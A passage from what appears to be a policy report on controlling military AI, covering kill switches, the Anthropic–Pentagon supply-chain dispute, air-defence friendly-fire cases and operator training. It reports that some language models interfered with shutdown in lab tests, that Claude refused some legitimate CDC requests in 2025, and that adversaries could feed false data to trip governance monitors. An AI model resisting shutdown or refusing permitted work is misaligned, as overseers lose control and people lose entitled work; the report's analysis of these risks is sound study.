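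The scenario is invented, and Sahoo reports no trial with real or simulated drones. He acknowledges that the measures still need calibration and may overload operators. His figures depend heavily on that calibration. He compares the response to corrections with a target of 1 at the start of the mission, but with a target of 0.6 after the partly ignored order. With a target of 1 throughout, the low point would be 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the edge of the level where every action needs permission.

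The budget for irreversible actions has a similar problem. Each drone may use five points before it must stop and ask. But once it has used more than two, the remaining share is below 0.6. This lowers the score and limits the drone to reversible actions, so a commander who grants five points in practice grants only two.

An enemy could also attack the score by supplying false data that lowers one of the measures, which would restrict agents that are working properly. Sahoo calls this denial of governance. It resembles jamming a weapon that stops when it loses contact. Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret, but this may make it harder for the commander to predict when the agents will stop.

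A more limited form of continuous measurement already exists. According to the California court, the government version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Sahoo's proposal would connect such scores to automatic restrictions. For now, the individual tests may be the useful part of his proposal. A buyer could use them without the combined score, for example by requiring that an agent carry out at least 90% of a large correction, the minimum Sahoo proposes.

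Some language models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, which is a good reason to put the off switch outside the model, where it can cut off the model's access and tools whatever the model does. These tests don't show that any fielded military system has resisted shutdown, or how often one would. Researchers often design them to provoke bad behaviour, and a fielded model may have different training and far fewer permissions. But a model that behaved well in an office trial may behave differently once it has the tools to act on a military network, so testers need to try the shutdown on the complete system.

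### Who should hold the switch

Four parties could switch off a military AI model, and they differ in what they can reach and what they know.

| Holder | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Their own session or agent | Cannot see the same fault elsewhere |
| Commander | All use in one unit or operation | May keep a faulty tool because the mission depends on it |
| Ministry | Every copy on its own networks | Learns of faults late, and may disable sound uses as well |
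| Supplier | A service that runs on its own computers, and the supply of new versions | Does not see the operation or answer for it |

An operator who sees nonsensical output should be able to stop using the software without anyone's permission. Restarting it should require the approval of a commander who knows what the fault was. The ministry needs its own switch to turn the software off when a fault affects every unit.

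The supplier may be the first to learn of a fault, because it hears from all its customers. That is a strong reason to require it to warn the ministry at once. It is a weaker reason to let the supplier stop the model, because the supplier can't know whether an air-defence crew is relying on the software at that moment. A supplier can cut off a model that runs on its own computers, but it needs a connection to reach a copy on the ministry's.

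A government can also force a supplier to cut off access to its models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals. A similar order could cut off an allied headquarters from an American model that was working properly.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

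Two lawsuits in 2026 concerned the supplier's power over a military model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

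The government refused the limits, arguing that the president and his appointees decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also said he doubted that the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court file to link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

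On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The president issued his order to all agencies the next day, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

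### Two rulings under two statutes

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the company did not meet the definition in the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

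Much of her reasoning rested on what Anthropic could physically do. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that it cannot see the department's prompts. The two prohibitions on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government had by then backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

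On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. It applied a broader statute from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that this requires no bad motive, so even a well-meaning supplier's influence over its model can be a security risk. They rejected the claim of retaliation because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

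The majority responded to the missing kill switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using a model "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the opinion. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), when he said that the AI everyone would need in three months would be totally different from the current one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

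Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, but not restrictions that a contractor states openly and enforces honestly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors.

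The two rulings conflict on whether the government retaliated, but they are compatible on the meaning of "supply-chain risk". The statutes define the term differently, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The exclusion under the 2018 statute remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

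### Control over the next version

Lin focused on the model already in use. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could stop a deployed copy, so the evidence on that question favours the company. The appeals court was concerned with the model's future replacement, and the majority is right that a supplier has real influence there. The size of that risk depends on what the Pentagon can detect before it accepts a new version.

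The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. These tests can reveal a model that refuses common military tasks, but they may miss refusals that occur only in rare situations, which are the kind that would matter most during an operation.

An incident in 2025 gives some support to both sides. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the court file suggests malice or negligence, so the incident shows that a supplier's training can block a function without hostile intent. But the refusals affected particular requests, not the whole system, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve them.

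Changing supplier would end the contract dispute, but the Pentagon would still depend on a company to train its models. Even if that company accepts all lawful uses, the next version it trains may refuse a lawful order by mistake. The Pentagon can reply that a company with declared objections is more likely to build them into its models. That is a reason to prefer another supplier, but tests of a finished model can't easily show whether a company has done this.

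Whichever supplier it chooses, a ministry can limit the risk by keeping the last approved version of the model ready to run and by testing new versions for unwanted refusals as well as errors. A second supplier's model would provide a backup if the old and new versions shared a fault, but it would cost more, and staff would have to test it and practise with it before they needed it.

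## Whether a supervising operator steps in in time

Even a well-built off switch works only if the operator uses it in time. Crews have supervised automatic air-defence weapons since the 1980s, and several of these weapons have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft while a crew was watching. The official inquiries into those incidents are the best evidence on whether a human supervisor can catch a mistake in time.

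### Why supervisors act late

People struggle to keep watching for a rare event because their attention fades when nothing happens. Automation makes this harder by giving the crew less to do but more indicators to watch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from such a crew. He is an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot missiles, on and off, for more than 35 years. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

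Much of the panic comes from losing situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening around the weapon, what the system is doing about it and what is likely to happen next. An operator who handles every engagement gains this knowledge while doing so, but a supervisor who has only watched has to piece it together from the displays once something looks wrong. Hawley reports considerable evidence that such supervisors notice abnormal situations later and take longer to regain control.

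An operator who has fallen behind events can catch up fastest by trusting the system. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, grows with the system's record of success. A crew that has seen a hundred correct labels has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so it stops making the checks that would reveal an error. Distrust is also dangerous, because a crew that insists on examining every missile will let some through when dozens arrive at once.

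Finally, the crew may have only a minute, or a few seconds, to decide. If they spend 40 seconds of that minute understanding the situation, they have 20 seconds left to question the label, but they can accept it immediately.

### How a Patriot battery fires

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort its missiles in flight.

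According to Hawley, engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. When it entered service in 1984, the Army therefore told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came to rely on the mode. In that mode, operators had few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

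### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The system's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, traces the error to decisions made well before that night. The battery's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the descending jet met them. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter. The jet also failed to answer the battery's Identification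 Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge to which a military aircraft's transponder replies. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The coalition also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and waiting might have killed them if the original classification had been right.

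The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and disciplined nobody. Its findings are compatible with those of the British inquiry, because that inquiry counted the same rules among the causes.

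The Tornado case is strong evidence about misplaced trust and lack of time, but weak evidence about fading attention, since the crew noticed the track and acted on it. It also does not show a machine firing by itself because, according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second check before each engagement.

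On 2 April, eleven days after the first incident, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

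Hawley describes the last step differently. By his account, the officer directing the batteries said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that they should prepare. The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The supposed ballistic missile was a false track caused by radar interference. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

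The two versions imply different remedies. If the officer ordered a launch, the main problem was that three groups reinforced one another's mistake, and they needed a source of information that did not depend on Patriot radars. If he ordered only preparation, the problem was a control that did two things at once. Hawley's version has the advantage of explaining how a jet came to look like a missile, which the official summary did not. Hawley also led the Army's later work on operator vigilance. But he had warned against the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so his account supports a view he already held.

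Whether anyone should have stopped the missile in flight is also disputed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroying eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The Board found that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many coalition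 aircraft.

Patriot carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18% of them were wrong. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, those two mistakes are a rate of only about one in 20,000. The rates differ because friendly aircraft were much more common than enemy missiles, the same effect that makes most alarms from a good fault monitor false. A crew could see the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still be wrong to trust it when it reported an attack.

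The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make this possible. It also wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and to set up safe return corridors for aircraft. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, went further and barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to request permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the effect of the restriction was never tested.

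With only two incidents and so many contributing faults, nobody can calculate how many friendly aircraft a semi-automatic Patriot would have hit in the same war. The next case shows that the same kind of error can happen even when a human decides to fire.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system has an automatic mode for large attacks, but the captain ordered the launch himself.

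Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis's sensor data on the airliner were accurate. The crew still concluded that a fighter was diving towards them. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

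One error began when an operator picked up a military identification code and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, which the Iranian military also used. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as the plane flew away. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 identification.

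A second error came when the airliner was between 12 and 15 nautical miles away and a crew member reported that it was descending. Three others shared this belief, although the inquiry couldn't establish whether they had reached it independently. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. He had learned of the contact less than five minutes earlier, and during that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, manoeuvring hard and coping with a jammed gun.

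Crowe thought neither error was likely to have decided the outcome. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and it could have attacked from its true altitude. He was defending a captain he considered blameless, and he placed the main responsibility on Iran. Yet he recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which suggests he thought the existing one made the mistake too easy. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests for combat readiness.

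In his CNAS paper, Robert Work blames cognitive overload and argues that software that combined and processed the data better might have prevented the disaster. That is plausible for the altitude, because a computer can easily work out from successive readings whether an aircraft is climbing. It is less convincing for the identification, because the software would also have had to weigh a stray military code, and Patriot's software gave too much weight to a missing reply.

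Telling operators to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew, who misread mostly correct data, but made things worse for the Patriot crews, who believed an incorrect label. The Vincennes case is weak evidence of how well people supervise a weapon that fires by itself, because in that incident Aegis fired only when ordered to.

### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

The clearest case of a late stop came on the night of 21 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing. The two aviators in one jet ejected before the first missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

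During the incident in which USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. The carrier group's legal officer had also noticed friendly tracks where others saw a missile. Yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them.

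Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could protect only the next aircraft. The crew had already targeted a third jet. Even a prompt order might have come too late to stop the second launch, though it could still have let the crew abort that missile.

The investigators attributed the mistake to poor situation awareness. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch did not know it was not working that night. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours that evening. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The investigators still held the captain responsible and judged his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", because he could have known about these problems and reduced them. In this incident too, people decided to fire, so it shows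 how slowly a crew can react to its own mistake but not how a crew would supervise an automatic weapon.

Friendly fire still happens. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December. The published accounts do not describe automation's role.

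### Twenty seconds for each target

Operators also make short checks outside air defence. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. The six intelligence officers he interviewed said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

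The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could get through the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. The time pressure came from the length of the list and the pace of the bombing, not from an incoming missile. If 10% of the names were wrong, confirming that a target was male would catch only the errors that involved women.

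The officers spoke anonymously, and their accounts cannot show how common such short checks were. The military's denial mostly concerns the software's purpose and what the rules require, so officers may still have worked faster than the rules allowed. It is also unclear whether automation bias caused the short checks. Abraham's sources said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the reasons behind them. If so, the short checks were a policy, and warning individual officers about overtrust would not have changed them. Records of when each proposal appeared and when an officer approved it would help establish how long the checks took.

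### Singapore's objection

At the Geneva talks that ended in September 2026, Singapore argued that air defence leaves no time for a person to intervene meaningfully. It was objecting to a proposal, recorded in the United Nations transcript, that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore read this as a demand for constant human control, which it considered contrary to the idea of autonomy and impossible to carry out. If threats arrive within seconds, it argued, a person is unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity" to step in.

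The incidents above support part of this argument. If a crew with a minute could not correct a false label, a crew with five seconds has little chance. But the time available varies widely between incidents. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly five minutes, so a rule written for the fastest case would be too lenient in slower ones.

States that object that nobody can intervene meaningfully cannot consistently treat a supervisor's presence as evidence that a weapon is safe. Yet Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, partly because they are supervised. Supervision can mean very little in practice. American air-defence systems have long had to be under "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met when there was "a warm body" at the console.

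### Supervising the whole engagement

One reply to Singapore is that people need not judge every shot but can supervise the engagement as a whole, checking that the system is in the right mode, that its identification equipment works and that it is firing in the expected direction. These checks take minutes, and a crew can make many of them before an attack begins. This argument fits Norway's reading of the disputed text, which is that people must be able to make a judgement when the law requires one.

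On the Gettysburg, this kind of supervision might have prevented the first shot. A supervisor who knew that the IFF equipment had failed would have had reason to doubt every "unknown" label that night. Supervision could also have limited the damage after the first jet was hit. It would have helped the Tornado's crew less, because the battery fired at a single target and there was no later attack to stop. Only an earlier check, such as confirming that the battery had both identification codes, could have helped them.

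However, supervision at this level depends on the same fading attention. An officer who makes the same check every hour for three months can end up signing the form without really checking. Designers can help by making the system report its own condition, so that when an IFF receiver fails, a warning appears beside every label that depends on it. Patriot crews would also have needed more points at which they could restrict the automatic mode without shutting it off.

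### Holding fire unless someone consents

Another response is to make holding fire the default, so that the system does not fire when its crew is distracted. Patriot units tried a version of this by putting their launchers on standby, but according to Hawley, this failed because readying a launcher also released the weapon. A better design would require a separate order to fire after the launcher is readied, and would display the current mode beside the control.

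Requiring an operator's consent before firing does not prevent a mistaken attack if the operator believes a wrong label. The crew that shot down the Tornado would presumably have consented, and the captain of the Vincennes did. Requiring consent by default only for objects that might be aircraft, while allowing automatic fire at ballistic missiles, would not have saved the F/A-18 either, because the system had reported a ballistic missile.

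Holding fire on an uncertain track was sensible in the 2003 war, when there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, but it is much less suitable when dozens of missiles attack at once. Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he accepts that crews need a high degree of automation in such an attack.

### Moving the decision earlier

If there is no time to decide during an attack, people can decide beforehand. Canada told the Geneva meeting that people may act before or during an attack, and that their control may be direct or indirect. Israel went further, arguing that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

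This is the most convincing reply in the Tornado's case, because several measures that might have protected the jet did not depend on anyone acting quickly. Tighter classification criteria might have kept the software from identifying it as a missile. Loading the second code would have given the battery another way to recognise it. Planners could also have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, which the British inquiry thought might have put the jet on a different path.

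But a decision made in advance rests on assumptions that can fail later. The ground crew tested the Tornado's transponder before take-off and found it working. Pakistan's delegate raised a related problem with a rule that requires only a prior determination. A state could make one in good faith and satisfy the rule, "whatever capacity" it then had to restrain the system. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

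Air-defence crews can combine the two by switching to automatic mode when many missiles are on the way and returning to approving each shot once the attack ends and aircraft start coming home. But they would respond more slowly to a missile that arrives without warning. The rule is also unclear when an attack and returning aircraft coincide, as in the Red Sea, where the Gettysburg's crew was expecting Houthi missiles while the carrier's own jets were coming in to land.

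## Training operators and commanders

Training can make a crew worse at catching a machine's mistakes. Before a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the software. That crew would have met a guideline that required only "adequate training". A useful requirement specifies what people must be able to do and how an examiner can test it.

### Seven subjects

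For a loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles, a syllabus could look like this.

| Subject | What the operator should be able to do |
|---|---|
| What the system does and cannot do | Name the target types in its library and what the software ignores, such as a hospital next to a radar |
| Conditions it was tested in | Read a map and a forecast and say whether testers flew it in such conditions |
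| Signs of failure | Pick out the recordings in which the software confuses vans with armoured vehicles |
| When to distrust it | Say how often its alarms are real and when a needless pause costs less than a missed fault |
| How to stop it | Hold fire, abort and deactivate from memory, and confirm on the display that each command worked |
| How to carry on without it | Finish the task by selecting each target by hand, or pass it to another unit |
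| Legal duties | Recognise events that require breaking off an attack, such as a surrender |

Operator training can easily leave out the conditions in which a weapon was tested, because the engineers who know them rarely teach the course. Suppose testers flew a munition for 200 hours in daylight and five at dusk. An operator who has learned only its overall accuracy has no reason to be more careful at dusk. A card listing the light, weather and terrain in which the munition was tested would help more than a lecture on neural networks.

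The training paragraph of the Political Declaration covers the first four subjects in general terms but does not mention practice in stopping the system or working without it.

### Commanders, maintainers and legal advisers

Commanders need less practice at the controls than operators do and more practice setting limits, because they choose the search area, the time limit and the number of weapons. They also decide how many drones each operator supervises, which affects how long a fault goes unnoticed. An examiner could give them a plan that sends a munition into conditions in which it hasn't been tested and see whether they find the problem.

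Maintainers have to tell the crew how a broken part affects the display. On the Gettysburg, the people on watch did not know that their identification equipment was not working. A warning such as "do not rely on any label of unknown aircraft tonight" is more useful to them than "receiver fault" in a logbook. Maintainers also load software, so they should check that each weapon runs a version its operators have trained on.

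Treaties require states to instruct their forces in the law of armed conflict, but a legal adviser to a unit with AI weapons also needs to know statistics. Suppose software labels 90% of military vehicles and 90% of civilian vehicles correctly. In a district with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it will flag nine military vehicles and 99 civilian ones as military, so only 8% of the flagged vehicles are lawful targets. An adviser who hears "90% accurate" and does not ask how many civilian vehicles are present could approve a search area where most of the flagged vehicles are civilian. Advisers should also practise calling for a cease-fire, since they may notice an error that others miss, as a legal officer did in the Gettysburg incident.

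### The training clauses of Directive 3000.09

At the Department of Defense, the under secretary for personnel sets policy on training individuals, units and staffs. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The services must also review the training periodically to make sure that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The senior commanders who run operations must use the weapons in ways consistent with that training.

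If a weapon needs senior approval, three senior officials also verify before fielding that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. They check that the training, together with the weapon's interface and doctrine, has been "demonstrated" to let people exercise judgement over the use of force.

The duty to certify covers operators but not commanders, and an attendance sheet could satisfy it because it requires training but not a passed test. The demonstration before fielding is stricter, but it examines the programme as a whole, not each new operator. The directive sets no minimum hours, refresher interval or pass mark. It could have required the services to set and publish these figures for each weapon, since a single figure could hardly suit both a torpedo and a drone. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so its training clauses do not cover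 an analyst who approves targets proposed by decision-support software.

### Refreshers and software updates

Initial qualification should end with a test on the weapon's own control station. Experience on another drone helps with flying, but an operator may lose seconds in an emergency if the hold-fire button is in a different place.

Operators can lose emergency skills even if they use a system daily, because they may fly for a year without using the backup stop. To find out how often operators need refresher training, a unit could retest a third of them without warning after one month, another third after three months and the rest after six. If 95%, 90% and 70% pass, and the unit wants a pass rate of at least 90%, the interval should be no longer than three months. The HALO bill, proposed in the United States in 2026, provides for a quarterly review of training, but officials can carry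 out that review without retesting any operators.

A software update can make an operator's experience misleading. An operator who has learned over months that the software confuses vans with armoured vehicles at dusk will keep watching for that error, but the new version may work well at dusk and fail in snow. The problem is greater with language models, because a new version may change all their weaknesses at once.

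The directive requires testers to check that software changes have not degraded critical safety features and to identify any new operating states. It does not require retraining, apart from the periodic review. The services could use the testers' results to decide who needs retraining. If a change affects nothing that an operator sees or does, a written notice is enough. If it alters which objects the software recognises, operators should have a session with new recordings of the software's errors. If it adds an operating state or changes how the weapon stops, operators should requalify before they use the updated weapon.

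### Courses in 2025 and 2026

*U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Launches Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course* (Herlick, 2025) describes a three-week course on small attack drones that the US Army's aviation school at Fort Rucker began in August 2025. The first 28 students spent 20 to 25 hours on a simulator before they flew real drones. They also learned to direct artillery fire from drone video and to print spare parts. The course's director, who had built it in 90 days, called it "a catch-up". By July 2026 the school had raised the number of live engagements from five to 12 and was running the course six times a year, according to *Fort Rucker’s Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training* (Herlick, 2026).

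The school treats 20 to 25 hours as the threshold for proficiency, a figure it took from interviews with allied forces. Hours of practice don't measure ability, though, and two students with 25 hours each may differ widely in how quickly they notice a fault.

Other courses are shorter. One planned for Fort Benning lasts a week and includes 22 hours of live flight on several systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones*. Its graduates then have to certify on their own unit's drones, which is sensible because the general skill carries over but the controls may differ. The military police have a two-week course, described in the U.S. Army's *USAMPS tailors new advanced UAS operator training to meet MP-specific warfighting demands*. The Army has also created a job specialty for drone operators. Nieberg (2026) reported in *The Army's new drone-first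 soldiers are already graduating from training school* that the Army trains about 30 of them a week in Arizona, which would be about 1,500 a year.

Fort Benning launched a three-week pilot course for leaders in February 2026. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) reports that the course is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants. The first week covers ground robots, the second covers small drones, radio spectrum, terrain and weather, and the third covers leadership and ethics. Each week ends with a planning exercise. In the first exercise, an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to the students' plans. That instructor could easily add a malfunction, such as a robot that reports the wrong position.

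Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, reported that ten warrant officers completed the longest course, 19 weeks of AI, coding, robotics and electronic warfare, in October 2026. They will advise commanders at brigade level and in Special Forces groups, where the programme's architect had found "a gap in understanding" of how to use robots in operations. They could tell a commander which conditions a weapon has never been tested in. One graduate said the course assumes that the technology will change, and the Special Forces' training chief also emphasised this in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026).

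None of these news articles gives a pass mark or mentions a drill for malfunctions or emergency shutdown, though instructors may well teach such drills. Much of the operator training is also for drones that pilots fly by hand. It builds good reflexes, but pilots who are busy steering don't practise the monitoring and questioning that make up most of the work of supervising a weapon that selects its own targets. Published figures on training for AI-enabled weapons are even scarcer outside the United States. NATO's strategy, for example, includes the goal of an AI-ready workforce but sets no training hours or test.

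### Does knowing about AI help?

The largest experiment on AI knowledge and military judgement suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge each one friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

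Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

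A one-day awareness course could therefore move soldiers from the bottom of the AI background scale, where people were cautious, to the middle, where they were overconfident. But the experiment did not train anyone, so people with more AI background may have differed in other ways. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Half the advice was correct, so people who changed their answers less often were not necessarily right more often.

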